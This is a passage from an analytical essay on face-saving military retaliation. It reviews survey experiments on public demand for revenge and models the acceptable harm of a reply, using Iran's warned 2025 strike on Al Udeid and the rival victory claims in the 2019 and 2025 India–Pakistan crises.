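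The paper's conference summary predicts that both kinds of inconsistency will bring disapproval but reports no measured effects, so it does not yet show how strongly a pledge of restraint constrains Beijing. The choice of excuses is still informative because they come from common Chinese diplomatic language, and "betrayal of trust" is what a government would say if it declared the matter closed and the first striker then attacked again.

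### The wish to balance suffering

In *Cycle of Suffering*, Zhang (2025) argues that people support military retaliation to balance the suffering the enemy has inflicted on their own group, often without regard for the consequences. If they mainly wanted consistency, a careful leader could satisfy them fairly easily by promising little. Zhang, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested this argument with a preregistered experiment, in which the hypotheses and planned analysis are recorded before the data are collected.

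In the scenario, China retaliates during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait to deter the United States from intervening. Heavier suffering on the American side increased support for going further, when it should have reduced support if deterrence worked on the public. The effect also appeared when the American retaliation would be secret. This is good evidence for revenge as a motive, because a secret strike could not deter other states by showing them American resolve. But respondents knew about the secret option only because the survey described it, so the result does not show that covert revenge would satisfy a real public.

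*Tying The Adversary's Hands* (Cho 2018) argues that one state's escalation can make its adversary more resolved, which Cho calls a provocative effect and attributes to anger and concern for honour. The survey experiment compared people who read about a provocation with a control group, then tested whether anger and concern for honour explained the change in resolve. Zhang's account focuses on how much one's own side has suffered, whereas Cho's allows even harsh rhetoric or low-level violence to provoke. Cho's account fits the president's radar post better, because a strike that kills nobody can still insult the state it hits.

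The public desire for revenge narrows the acceptable range from both ends. Forty deaths at the fuel plant would raise *D*, the lower end, and push the president towards a larger strike, and careful wording would not bring *D* back down. Every death from her strike would make the neighbour's public angrier and lower *T*, the harm their leader can leave unanswered, which makes a larger strike more dangerous.

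The Chinese results and Zhang's may be compatible. Tough talk and good reasons could satisfy the public in a dispute over reefs and patrol boats, but not after people have died. If so, a government could better predict what its public will accept from the number killed in the first strike than from any general measure of nationalism. However, no single experiment has compared the two situations, and Zhang's evidence comes from one scenario.

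### Publics in states that are under attack

In *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia*, Clary, Lalwani and Siddiqui (2021) noted that most research looked at leaders who start a crisis, so they designed an experiment about leaders who respond to an adversary's provocation. Their 1,823 respondents lived in Punjab, Pakistan's largest province. The experiment varied whether the leader escalated or de-escalated, whether he was a soldier or a civilian, and whether he stressed the dangers of conflict.

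Respondents preferred escalation, even though the leader had made no earlier threat to uphold. This supports the view that most of *D* comes from the provocation. Military leaders got more support than civilian leaders when they escalated, but no more when they de-escalated. A general may therefore have more to gain from a strike than an elected prime minister, but no more freedom to hold back.

Warning the public about the dangers of conflict reduced the support a leader lost by de-escalating. It did not remove what Clary and colleagues call the opportunity cost, the support a leader would have gained by escalating. As an invented example, suppose a leader has 50 per cent approval and would rise to 62 by escalating. If he explains a decision to de-escalate well and ends up at 49, he has lost only one point, but his rivals can advocate a policy that would have left him thirteen points higher.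 A leader can therefore feel heavy pressure to strike even when restraint would barely reduce his approval.

Whether a symbolic strike gets the 62 or the 49 depends on whether people see it as escalation or as backing down. Missiles fired across a border look like escalation, but people may come to see the strike as backing down if opposition politicians persuade them that the target was an empty hill.

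The pressure may also fade by the time people vote. *Voters and Foreign Policy* reports a conjoint experiment in which 1,990 respondents in Pakistan chose between invented candidates who differed on several features at once, allowing researchers to compare how much each feature mattered. Respondents punished candidates who favoured friendly relations with India only modestly, and attitude to India mattered least of the five features tested. People in Punjab were less likely than others to punish dovish candidates, although respondents in the same province had preferred escalation in the crisis experiment. A provocation apparently draws attention to a subject that otherwise decides few votes, which would give leaders a reason to respond quickly and visibly.

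Nguyen Cao (2024) points out in *To War or Not to War* that in earlier experiments the disputed territory never changed hands. The paper's own experiment describes a fait accompli in which Japan has already lost the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, which it controls in reality and China claims. A leader who backs down in that scenario accepts a visible loss, and a leader who did not respond to the destruction of a fuel plant would be in a similar position.

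Another experiment, in Taiwan, concerned Kinmen, a group of islands that Taiwan governs just off the Chinese coast. Respondents opposed both fighting and backing down. They might accept face-saving retaliation as an option between the two, or they might see a token strike as both dangerous and shameful.

Opinion on Kinmen also seems to depend on the question. *Who Would Defend Kinmen and Matsu* describes surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which people approved of defending Taiwan's outlying islands about as much as defending Taiwan itself against a Chinese attack or blockade. It is easier to approve of defence in principle than of a particular leader who has just taken the country to war. A government that relied only on surveys about one of these questions could badly misjudge what its public would accept.

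### What a vignette leaves out

A survey respondent who reads that forty soldiers died knows the soldiers are invented, whereas after a real raid people see funerals on television and learn the names of the dead. If Zhang is right about suffering, surveys probably understate the demand for revenge after a deadly attack. But respondents answer without hearing sirens or wondering whether their own power station is next, and real fear might make them more cautious. Nobody can tell from the vignettes which error is larger.

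The researcher also tells every respondent what happened, and respondents have little reason to doubt it. In a crisis, the government may be the only source on what its missiles hit, and state media can repeat its version for days. Exaggeration, *x* in the model of the acceptable range, works by changing beliefs about what happened, which a vignette fixes in advance. The reminders of recent events that Weiss and Dafoe used in one experiment bring real memories into the survey, but they are still very different from a week of continuous coverage.

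Elite rivals are also mostly missing from these experiments. Trager and Vavreck included party cues, but a real opposition decides its position after seeing the strike and may have its own sources in the army. The problem is worse in autocracies. A national survey in China can measure what ordinary citizens think of their government, but according to Weeks, senior officials are the people who could remove an autocrat, and few of them answer surveys.

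Most vignettes also stop after the leader's decision. A real public sees what the other side does next and revises its opinion of the first reply. The president's strike on the ridge may look clever if the neighbour stays quiet, but if the neighbour bombs the power stations a week later, people who applauded the strike may decide that it was too weak or that she should never have fired. An approval rating taken on the evening of the strike would miss these changes.

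### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test whether people accept a strike as retaliation when they know their leader designed it to do little harm. The closest is Erik Lin-Greenberg's experiment on substitutes for force, such as exercises and weapons tests. In the other studies, researchers compare action with inaction, or one excuse with another, and infer what people want from the difference.

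A direct test would vary the first raid's death toll and the leader's response. Some respondents would read that the raid killed forty people, and others that it killed nobody. The leader would then do nothing, hit an empty site, hit an empty site but claim to have killed forty, or actually kill forty. If people care about visible action, all three strikes should win similar approval. If they want revenge, hitting an empty site should do well only after the bloodless raid, or when they believe the false claim. To separate a concern for consistency from these two motives, researchers could also vary whether the leader had promised anything beforehand. They should ask respondents both whether they approve of the leader and whether they want another strike, since a person can approve of a reply and still want more.

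Such an experiment in one country would estimate *D* and leave *T* unknown. *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Quek, Kohama and Tago 2024) used a "mirror experiment" to study reputations and audience costs in a real conflict. A paired design could work here too, with one public judging the strike its country launched and the other judging the strike its country received. Some versions would also have to tell both groups about the advance warning. The president's six hours of notice may be what persuades the neighbour's public to let the matter drop, and her own public could well hear of it by the end of the week.

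## Announced strikes on prepared targets

The president in the invented case warned her neighbour six hours ahead and aimed at a post whose crew could leave. Iran did something similar on 23 June 2025, when it fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar that was almost empty by then. Commercial satellites photographed the base before and after the attack. Three governments have described the attack in some detail, but they disagree about how many missiles Iran fired and who warned whom.

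### From the bombing to the ceasefire

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined the war on 22 June. In the early hours of that day, local time, six American B-2 bombers dropped 12 bunker-busting bombs on the nuclear site at Fordow and a seventh dropped two on Natanz, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June*. Cruise missiles from a submarine struck a third site, at Isfahan. In this exchange, the United States struck first and Iran retaliated.

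FDD's Long War Journal's *Iran launches missile attack on US base in Qatar* (2025) notes that President Donald Trump had threatened to meet any Iranian retaliation with overwhelming force. *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (Parry, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) records a narrower warning, that the United States would respond if Iran harmed American personnel. The narrower warning left Iran able to fire missiles as long as it hurt no Americans, while the broader one left it no safe reply.

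Al Udeid was an obvious target. It is the largest American base in the Middle East and the forward headquarters of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. Salem, in *How Qatar defused Iran's attack on the largest US-run base*, reports that Iran had told Qatar months earlier that an American attack on Iranian soil would make such bases legitimate targets. The Americans began clearing the base before they bombed Iran, and so before Iran had a retaliation to announce. Parry and colleagues note that the aircraft that normally stood in the open were gone in satellite images from 17 June. Sharifi (2025), in *Iran's Attack On US Air Base In Qatar Highly Symbolic*, puts the number removed at about 40.

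On 23 June, most of the people left. In his *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025), General Dan Caine, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, said signs of an Iranian attack began to arrive that morning. About 44 American soldiers stayed behind with two batteries of Patriot air-defence missiles, alongside Qatari crews. Qatar closed its airspace, and the American and British governments told their citizens there to take shelter.

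Accounts differ on how the warning travelled. A source told Reuters that Iran had coordinated the strike with Qatar (Landay and Ward, *Iran briefed Qatar in advance of strikes on US bases, sources say*). In another Reuters report, carried by the Jerusalem Post, a senior regional source said that Iran had warned the United States through two diplomatic channels hours before the strike, and had also warned Doha. Majed al-Ansari, the spokesman of Qatar's foreign ministry, denied this, telling Salem that Doha had received intelligence from Washington but no direct warning from Iran, and that he would not put his own daughter under missiles for a political outcome. *Qatar tells of huge cost of Iranian missile attack* (Porter, 2025) reports that a week later he still rejected claims of coordination but said that a first warning had come on the morning of the attack.

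Qatar had good reason to deny any part in an arrangement that brought missiles down over its capital. Iran probably gave notice in some form, since Trump and unnamed sources in the region agree that it did, but how much detail it gave is less certain. Trump later described a friendly negotiation. In remarks that TRT World quotes, he said the Iranians asked whether they could take 14 shots at one o'clock, and he told them that was fine. He also said that the defenders shot down every missile, which is untrue, so the rest of his account needs some caution too.

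The missiles came at about 7.30 p.m. Qatari time. Just before the explosions, Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian posted that Iran had not started the war and did not want it but would not leave an attack unanswered (Rising, Gambrell and Lidman, 2025, *Iran launches limited retaliation to U.S. attack on nuclear sites*). State television announced the strike to martial music. Iranian officials immediately said they had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs and had chosen a base away from populated areas.

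Trump replied on social media about three hours after the attack. He called the attack "a very weak response", thanked Iran for the early notice and said he hoped the Iranians had got it out of their system, according to Axios' *Trump calls for ending war after Iran's retaliatory missile attack* (2025). About two hours later he announced a ceasefire, under which Iran would stop at midnight Washington time and Israel would follow at noon.

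Other pressures for a ceasefire were already at work before Iran's missile attack. The head of Israel's armed forces had told his government the day before that he needed only a few more days, and a White House official told Axios that Trump wanted a deal and no more war. According to al-Ansari, Trump telephoned the emir of Qatar just after the attack to say that Israel would accept a ceasefire and to ask him to bring in the Iranians. Qatari officials were discussing how to retaliate against Iran when he called. Al-Ansari also stressed how much national pride mattered to both Israel and Iran in the talks. The strike may have removed an obstacle, because Iran could now stop without having left the American bombing unanswered, but it probably didn't make anyone want peace.

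### What the missiles hit

Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who carried out the attack, said six missiles had hit the base, according to the South China Morning Post's *Explosions boom in Qatar as Iran launches missile attack*. Trump said Iran had fired 14, and that the defenders had shot down 13 and "set free" the last because it was heading somewhere harmless. Janes, a defence publication, reports that a Qatari general said the defenders shot down the first seven missiles before they reached Qatari territory and 11 of the next 12, and that one landed inside the base and caused no losses.

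On 11 July, the Associated Press published satellite images showing a white dome at Al Udeid on the morning of the attack and its absence two days later. The dome housed a $15 million terminal for secure communications (Gambrell, 2025, *Pentagon acknowledges Iran's attack on Qatar air base hit dome*). A nearby building had some damage, and the rest of the base looked largely untouched. Within hours, a Pentagon spokesman confirmed that an Iranian ballistic missile had hit the dome, but he called the damage minimal and said the base was fully operational. The Pentagon had not acknowledged any damage before then, according to Task & Purpose's *More damage sustained than previously revealed in Iran missile attack* (2025). Caine had come closest on 26 June, when he mentioned reports of "something getting through".

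| Account | Missiles fired | Missiles stopped | Missiles that hit the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 23 June | 14 | not stated | 6 |
| Trump, 23 June | 14 | 13 | none mentioned |
| Qatari general, in Janes | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| Al-Ansari, in Porter | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Pentagon, 11 July | not stated | not stated | 1 |

The Qatari general's account of the hits has held up best. Iran appears to have claimed six hits when there was one, and Trump didn't mention that one. Nobody has said publicly whether the missile that hit the dome was the one Trump described as set free. If it was, the crews either misjudged its path or called it harmless because no people were in the way.

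Some Iranian claims went much further. The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, said the base had been "smashed". Ahmad Alamolhoda, a hard-line cleric and adviser to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the strike had destroyed all the base's equipment and cut its links with other American bases. Gambrell suggests Alamolhoda may have known about the dome. If so, he was exaggerating a real hit, which is safer than inventing one.

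In the model of the acceptable range, the five extra hits are *x*, the exaggeration believed at home. Iranians could not easily check the claim of six hits, because an internet shutdown had cut most of them off from foreign news, and Trump had already told Americans that hardly anything had happened. He could therefore leave the claim alone, which made *k* close to zero. The delay in the news about the dome also helped, because the ceasefire had lasted more than two weeks by the time Americans saw the pictures. If the pictures had appeared on the evening of 23 June, Trump would have had a harder time calling the attack weak, although he could still have pointed out that nobody was hurt.

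The discrepancy in the missile counts remains unexplained. Caine described a sky full of boosters, interceptors and debris, which may have inflated the Qatari count. Or Iran may have fired more missiles than it announced, in which case only the announced number matched the number of American bombs. Trump repeated the figure of 14 anyway, and it became the accepted number in both capitals.

### How each part of the strike looked to each audience

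Matching the number of American bombs let Iran's leaders claim at home that their response was fair. According to India TV, the Council's statement quoted a verse of the Quran about answering an assault in the same way. The match depended partly on leaving out the cruise missiles fired at Isfahan, and it was in numbers rather than harm. The American bombs weighed 30,000 pounds each, and international inspectors expected them to have caused very significant damage at Fordow. The matching number was also useful to Washington, because Iran's statement that it had fired one missile for each bomb gave American officials some reason to think that this was not the first salvo of a longer campaign.

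A small salvo is also easier to stop, and Michael Eisenstadt, in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Retaliation*, thinks Iran kept the number low to avoid overwhelming the defences. The low number could not have made the strike harmless by itself, and clearing the base did more to prevent deaths than the interceptors did. If each missile had a 13-in-14 chance of being stopped, roughly what the defenders achieved, the chance that at least one of the 14 would get through was about 65 per cent, so an Iranian planner who judged the defences correctly should have expected a hit.

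That is also why the choice of target mattered so much. At home, Iranian leaders could say they had struck the most important American base in the region. The Americans knew that the aircraft had left the base and that, because it was built to withstand attack, it was one of the least dangerous places for a missile to fall.

Qatar was a third audience, and the strike harmed it even though the message was meant for others. Porter reports that Al-Ansari told a panel hosted by an Italian institute that the attack was "not harmless". It closed Qatar's airspace for more than six hours, forced its national airline to divert flights and hurt the country's reputation for safety. Iran's Council insisted that the strike posed no danger to Qatar, and Pezeshkian expressed regret to the emir the next day. The invented president did not have this problem because the ridge she targeted belonged to the neighbour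 who had bombed her. A state that strikes its enemy's base in a third country also has to help the host save face, and may need the host to mediate that same evening.

Iran replied less than 48 hours after the American bombing, soon enough for the public to connect the two. It launched at dusk, when people in Doha could film the interceptions. The attack was over quickly, so Washington could treat it as finished. The same number of missiles, launched a few each night for a week, might have looked like a new campaign.

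The notice was useful abroad but awkward at home. It gave the Americans time to move people and Trump a reason to thank Iran publicly. But an Iranian who had just heard that his country had smashed the base might wonder why it had first warned the people there. Trump's thanks could have undermined Iran's account by making the warning common knowledge. It's hard to know whether they did, since the internet shutdown that protected the claim of six hits would have kept many Iranians from reading his post.

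Iran's message varied by audience. State television called the strike "a mighty and successful response" and Khamenei posted a picture of a burning American flag, as Axios' *No casualties reported after Iran missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar* (2025) reports. The Council, meanwhile, reassured Qatar. Eisenstadt notes that Iranian officials also played down the damage from the American bombing, and he thinks they did so to reduce the pressure for a stronger reply. In the model, this lowers *D*, the least harm that people at home will accept. It is also safer than exaggerating the reply because it gives the first striker nothing to answer.

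It is unclear how much pressure Khamenei faced. Parry and colleagues cite reports from opposition media and unnamed insiders that the former president Hassan Rouhani had urged senior clerics to press him for concessions, and that some officials had made plans to govern without him and negotiate a ceasefire. If the reports are right, some of the people best placed to remove Khamenei wanted the war to end, and the martial music was meant for other audiences.

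### Restraint or weakness?

Iran may have fired few missiles because it could launch only a few. Israeli air strikes had damaged Iran's ability to fire ballistic missiles, Parry and colleagues note, and its salvos had been shrinking since the start of the war. During the night before the Al Udeid attack, Iran sent only six or seven missiles at Israel, in at least four waves. But the salvo against Al Udeid was about twice as large as that night's total. Iran could also reach Qatar with short-range missiles, and Parry and colleagues could not tell whether Israel had reduced Iran's ability to launch those. Weakness may have limited the attack, but it does not explain why Iran gave a warning or chose an evacuated base.

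Iran's attack on Israel on 13 April 2024 is much harder to classify. Iran was retaliating for the killing in Damascus of Mohammad Reza Zahedi, a general in the Quds Force, the foreign-operations branch of the Revolutionary Guards. It sent about 300 drones and missiles, but Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them and the damage was slight. Tallis classes the attack as a performative strike and thinks Iran may have designed it to fail.

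Eisenstadt agrees that Iran signalled the attack well in advance but sees no reason to think it was symbolic. He argues that a few dozen weapons would have made an impressive show, so Iran must have sent 300 because it wanted some to get through. He doesn't see the signalling as restraint either, because Iran often enjoys telling its enemies what is coming, to frighten them and to show that it controls events. He thinks Iran wanted to preserve its honour by causing damage.

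The size of the salvo is good evidence for his view. Even if the defenders had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each weapon, the chance that at least one of 300 would get through was about 95 per cent. A government determined to hurt no one would not fire that many unless it expected the few that got through to land somewhere unimportant. But the size is not conclusive, because a planner who cares about the domestic audience may also prefer 300 weapons to 30, since the larger number sounds like a proper revenge.

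The order in which Iran launched its weapons is weak evidence for either side. Tallis relies partly on the fact that Iran sent its slow drones first, but an attacker who wanted to overwhelm the defences would do the same. Drones take hours to cover a distance that a ballistic missile covers in minutes, so they have to leave early to arrive at the same time as the missiles. Eisenstadt calls the attack poorly coordinated, which could mean that Iran tried to make them arrive together and failed.

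Tallis's argument about the consequences of failure is stronger. He points out that people did not expect much of Iran's weapons, that the government controls most of what Iranians hear about them, and that it could blame Western and Arab governments for helping Israel. Iran could therefore lose little face even if almost everything it fired was shot down. This makes a staged attack more attractive, but it also makes a failed real attack less embarrassing.

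### Counting the same evidence twice

An observer trying to decide between these readings can set out the reasoning in numbers. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that an attack was staged and that it was a serious attempt to do harm, so her starting odds are 1 to 1. She learns that the defenders stopped everything, which she considers three times likelier if the attack was staged. She also learns that the attacker gave notice, which she considers four times likelier if it was staged. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her to multiply the odds by the weight of each piece of evidence. If she treats the two pieces as separate, she gets

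1 × 3 × 4 = 12,

or odds of 12 to 1 that the attack was staged, a probability of about 92 per cent.

Advance notice and a failed attack are overlapping evidence that a strike was staged, so an analyst who treats them as separate will be too confident. Notice makes interception more likely whatever the attacker wants, because a defender who knows what is coming can point its batteries in the right direction and keep the crews awake. Staged attacks fail more often partly because they come with more notice, so an analyst who has already counted the notice and then gives the failure full weight is counting some of the same evidence twice.

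An invented set of 200 attacks shows how much this can matter. Half are staged and half are serious.

| What the observer learns | Staged attacks | Serious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, and the defender stops everything | 72 | 12 |
| Notice, and something gets through | 8 | 8 |
| No notice, and the defender stops everything | 12 | 16 |
| No notice, and something gets through | 8 | 64 |

These figures match everything she assumed. Notice precedes 80 of the staged attacks and 20 of the serious ones, a ratio of 4 to 1. The defender stops everything in 84 of the staged attacks and 28 of the serious ones, a ratio of 3 to 1. But among the attacks with both notice and full interception, 72 are staged and 12 are serious, so the correct odds that such an attack was staged are 6 to 1, half of what she calculated. After notice, the defender stops everything in 90 per cent of staged attacks and 60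 per cent of serious ones, so full interception multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If defenders did better against staged attacks only because of notice, the odds would stay at 4 to 1 after full interception.

The advance notice may also be weaker evidence that the attack was staged. If Eisenstadt is right that Iran sometimes announces attacks to frighten people, notice might be only twice as likely in a staged attack as in a real one, and the odds that this one was staged would fall from 6:1 to 3:1.

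The second row of the table overstates how much the hit on the dome weakens the case that Iran staged the attack on Al Udeid, because the table leaves out the evacuation. Iran gave notice and one missile got through, which in this invented set would bring the odds back to even. An observer who had believed Trump's first account would therefore have had to give up most of her confidence when the Pentagon confirmed the hit. But Iran did not need the defenders to stop every missile aimed at a nearly empty base, so a hit there is much weaker evidence of serious intent than a hit on a crowded barracks.

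### Evidence from before the launch

Advance warning, the target and the choice of weapons are better evidence of intent than the damage, but they still need checking. A government whose missiles have all failed has a strong incentive to claim afterwards that it warned the other side, so a warning is stronger evidence if someone recorded it before the launch.

Public signs before the launch against Al Udeid, including the closed airspace and the advice to take shelter, prove that the defenders expected an attack, but not that Iran told them. Qatari officials told Salem that their radar and intelligence had detected Iranian missile batteries moving towards Qatar that day, and that they had a clear idea of the target about an hour before the attack. A warning from the defender's own intelligence is as useful for intercepting missiles as one from the attacker, but it is not evidence of the attacker's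 restraint. Trump's claim that Iran gave notice is stronger evidence than most such claims because he was crediting an enemy with consideration, though the claim also gave him a reason not to retaliate.

Comparing an attack with the state's other attacks can also help to interpret it, if the circumstances are similar. Iran had also given notice before it struck Ain al-Asad, a base in Iraq housing American troops, in January 2020. Nobody died, although dozens were injured. Parry and colleagues think Iran took less risk at Al Udeid, where most people had left the base instead of sheltering in bunkers.

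The comparison is less helpful for April 2024. Iran's next attack on Israel, in October, relied on ballistic missiles, which gave the defenders far less time than slow drones. Iran may have left out the drones because it meant to do damage this time, which would fit the view that the April attack was staged, or because it had learned from the failure of a serious attack. Iran's later strikes on Al Udeid are a little more informative. In the 2026 war, its missiles reportedly put the base's air operations centre out of action, so it may well have been able to do more in June 2025 than destroy one dome, though it could also have improved its missiles or its aim in the meantime.

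## Rival victory claims in the India–Pakistan crises

Iran and the United States gave their publics very different accounts of the attack on Al Udeid. India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed countries that dispute Kashmir, have gone further. After exchanges of force in February 2019 and May 2025, each government told its people that it had won.

Al Majalla's *How India and Pakistan can pull back from the brink* suggested that rival claims of victory, whether or not they were true, could help both sides de-escalate.

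- The two publics are separate audiences, and each hears mainly its own government's account.
- Neither public can easily check what the strikes damaged.
- Each government gains more from telling its own story than from disproving the other's.
- Neither story requires another strike.

If all four hold, both leaders can stop without appearing to have lost.

### Why two accounts can be easier to live with than one

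Suppose, in line with Zhang's findings on revenge, that a public will let its leader stop once it believes the enemy has suffered at least as much as it has. Let *a* be the harm that Indians believe Pakistan has suffered and *b* the harm they believe India has suffered. Let *a′* and *b′* be what Pakistanis believe about the same two quantities. Both leaders can stop if

*a* ≥ *b* and *b′* ≥ *a′*.

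If everyone believes the same account, *a* equals *a′* and *b* equals *b′*, so both conditions hold only when the two countries have suffered equally. The conditions can hold without equal suffering if the publics believe different accounts. For example, Indians might believe that Pakistan suffered 8 and India 6, while Pakistanis believe that India suffered 2 and Pakistan 1, so each public thinks its own side came out ahead.

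A government can therefore help itself by exaggerating its own attack or understating the enemy's. In 2016, India announced "surgical strikes" across the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and Pakistan denied that they had happened, according to South Asian Voices. The denial set *a′* to zero, so Pakistan's leaders had no attack to avenge.

In 1999, India had understated Pakistan's role after intruders seized mountain posts at Kargil, in the part of Kashmir that India controls. The intruders were Pakistani paramilitary soldiers, but the Indian government kept calling them militants even after it learned who they were. Defense One's *India's and Pakistan's Lies Thwarted a War—For Now* (2019) argues that Indians would have been more outraged by soldiers, and that the label gave Pakistan's prime minister an honourable exit. The Indian government also had its own reasons for using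 the label, because it faced an election and had recently begun a peace process with him.

### Balakot, February 2019

On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary troops in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, faced an election within months and had promised vengeance. On 26 February, Indian aircraft attacked what his government described as the group's biggest training camp, near the Pakistani town of Balakot.

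India's Ministry of External Affairs announced that the strike had killed "a very large number" of militants, and called it a "non-military preemptive action". The ministry was telling Indians that the punishment had been heavy, and Pakistan that India had not attacked its armed forces. It gave no death toll, but Indian media reported about 300 dead, citing figures the government had leaked, so the public had a memorable number that no minister had to defend.

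Satellite images soon cast doubt on India's claim. Arab News' *Satellite images show madrasa buildings still standing at scene of Indian bombing* (2019) reports that Reuters examined pictures from 4 March showing at least six buildings still standing at the site. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist in such images, saw no bomb damage. He and a colleague told Reuters that bombs as large as those India was said to have used would have left obvious marks on the buildings (Onmanorama, 2019). DFRLab's *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* found impacts only in woodland, about 100 metres from the nearest structures.

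A bomb can destroy the inside of a building while leaving it looking intact from above. Newslaundry's *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment* (2019) describes a Syrian hangar that lost a few outer panels in a 2018 Israeli strike, although the blast destroyed almost everything inside. Defenders of the Indian account said that a penetrating bomb could likewise have made a small hole in the roof and killed everyone below. Ruser, in *India's strike on Balakot*, responds with a sharper image from the day after the strike, which shows undamaged roofs, and argues that even a bomb with less explosive would have left visible damage. ThePrint calls his analysis flawed because it assumes the air force gave its bombs the wrong coordinates. That objection concerns why the bombs might have missed and provides no evidence that they hit.

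Pakistan said its jets had chased the Indian aircraft away and that the Indian bombs had fallen on forest. It still promised to respond, because India had bombed its territory. The next day its aircraft struck what it called "non-military targets" on the Indian side, according to ISAS (2019), a research institute in Singapore. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured its pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman. It returned him on 1 March, and the crisis began to subside.

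Pakistan first said it had shot down two Indian planes and held two pilots, then reduced the claim to one of each, although its army spokesman again mentioned a second plane in April. India said its pilot Varthaman had shot down an American-made F-16 before a missile hit his own plane. RFE/RL found no evidence that a second Indian plane or an F-16 had been shot down.

In April, two unnamed American officials told *Foreign Policy* that the United States had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing, TIME reports. The count included jets Pakistan had bought from Jordan, according to The Wire. The Indian air force responded with electronic signatures and radio transcripts, which it called irrefutable but several analysts called circumstantial, according to Good Authority's *Did India shoot down a Pakistani F-16 in February?* (2019). The Pentagon had not publicly confirmed the count, so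 India's claim to have shot down an F-16 is doubtful but not conclusively disproved.

India's claim to have shot down a Pakistani fighter mattered because it let Indians see the last round as the loss of an old plane in exchange for a much better one. Without the claim, they would have seen only that India had lost a plane and Pakistan had captured a pilot, which would have put pressure on Modi to strike again.

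Exaggeration reduced India's need to do real damage in 2019, since Indians could believe their air force had killed 300 militants when it had probably hit trees. Ruser thinks that strong words at home and implied assurances to Pakistan let India satisfy its public without a wider war. But India may not have planned to do little harm. The government said it had meant to kill the people in the camp, and the weapon that an Indian defence official named to Reuters is designed for hardened targets such as concrete shelters. If the bombs missed, the claim hid a failed attempt at serious punishment. A hit could have made the crisis much harder to end, because Pakistan could not have told its people that the bombs had hit only trees.

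### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in the attack. On 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir and called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory". It said it had hit only "terrorist infrastructure" and had not attacked Pakistan's military.

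The fullest early assessment is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary. India claimed its strikes had killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said they had killed 40 civilians, including 15 children. Clary doubts that many militants were present, because Pakistan expected an attack and had tried to reduce the number of people at likely targets. He reads the strikes mainly as a signal that India could reach places it had previously left alone.

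Pakistan said within hours that it had shot down Indian jets, and it later put the number at six. Zernab (2026), writing for a Pakistani think tank, gives a figure of seven. Clary found evidence for up to four, and NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* lists four by type. An Indian air marshal said on 11 May that losses were part of combat and that all the pilots were home. At the end of May, General Anil Chauhan, the head of India's armed forces, admitted that India had lost aircraft, but he rejected Pakistan's figure of six and gave no number of his own. India also claimed to have shot down Pakistani aircraft. Clary considered this claim plausible but unsupported.

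On the night of 7 May, Pakistan appears to have sent drones towards about 15 places in India. India replied the next morning with drones against air-defence radars, and a similar exchange followed the next night. Shortly after midnight on 10 May, Indian defences seem to have intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile. India then struck at least 11 sites, including the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases with missiles and larger drones. According to BusinessWorld, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the strike on Nur Khan had left his country "no option but to retaliate". Clary thinks neither government could have been sure by then whose turn it was to retaliate. A ceasefire began on the afternoon of 10 May.

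| Claim | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| India, 2019: "a very large number" of militants dead at Balakot | Buildings intact and craters in woodland |
| India, 2019: one Pakistani F-16 shot down | US officials reportedly counted none missing |
| Pakistan, 2019: two Indian jets shot down | One confirmed |
| India, 7 May 2025: more than 100 terrorists killed | Clary thinks large numbers unlikely |
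| Pakistan, 7 May 2025: six Indian jets shot down | Evidence for up to four |
| Pakistan, 10 May 2025: "major damages" at 15 air bases | No visible meaningful damage; India admitted limited damage at four |
| India, 10 May 2025: 11 sites hit | Visible damage at most of the air bases; none confirmed at Rafiqui air base or three radar sites |

On this evidence, Pakistan's greatest success came on the first day and India's on the last. South Asian Voices argues that this sequence helped both governments, because each could base its claim of victory on a real achievement and say less about the rest. In 2019, by contrast, India had to base its claim on two events that had probably not happened.

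### How separate are the audiences?

Governments and their supporters work to keep domestic and foreign audiences apart. In 2019, India's ruling party and its followers called Indians who asked for evidence "anti-nationals", according to Defense One. In 2025, India ordered the social network X to block more than 8,000 accounts, according to *The night India wiped Pakistan off the map* in Pakistan's Express Tribune. The article also describes Indian television reports of a captured F-16 pilot who never appeared. Fabricated videos of officials apologising or conceding defeat also circulated.

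Friendly broadcasters can exaggerate more freely than a ministry. The government benefits when they air a leaked death toll or a made-up story about a pilot, and it can stay silent when the report is discredited. But it has less control over what viewers will expect next, and a public that believes its forces are winning easily may see no reason to stop fighting.

Separation can also prolong a crisis. Pakistan's military publicly denied the drone attacks of 7 and 8 May, so it got no credit for them at home, and most Pakistanis did not know that India's strikes on the radars were a reply. India announced that it had answered "in the same domain, with the same intensity", but this could reassure only people who believed Pakistan had attacked. Clary reports that some members of the Pakistani elite privately complained that their government should already have hit back. Pakistan's denial kept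 *b′* low while India's response raised *a′*, so the demand for retaliation grew.

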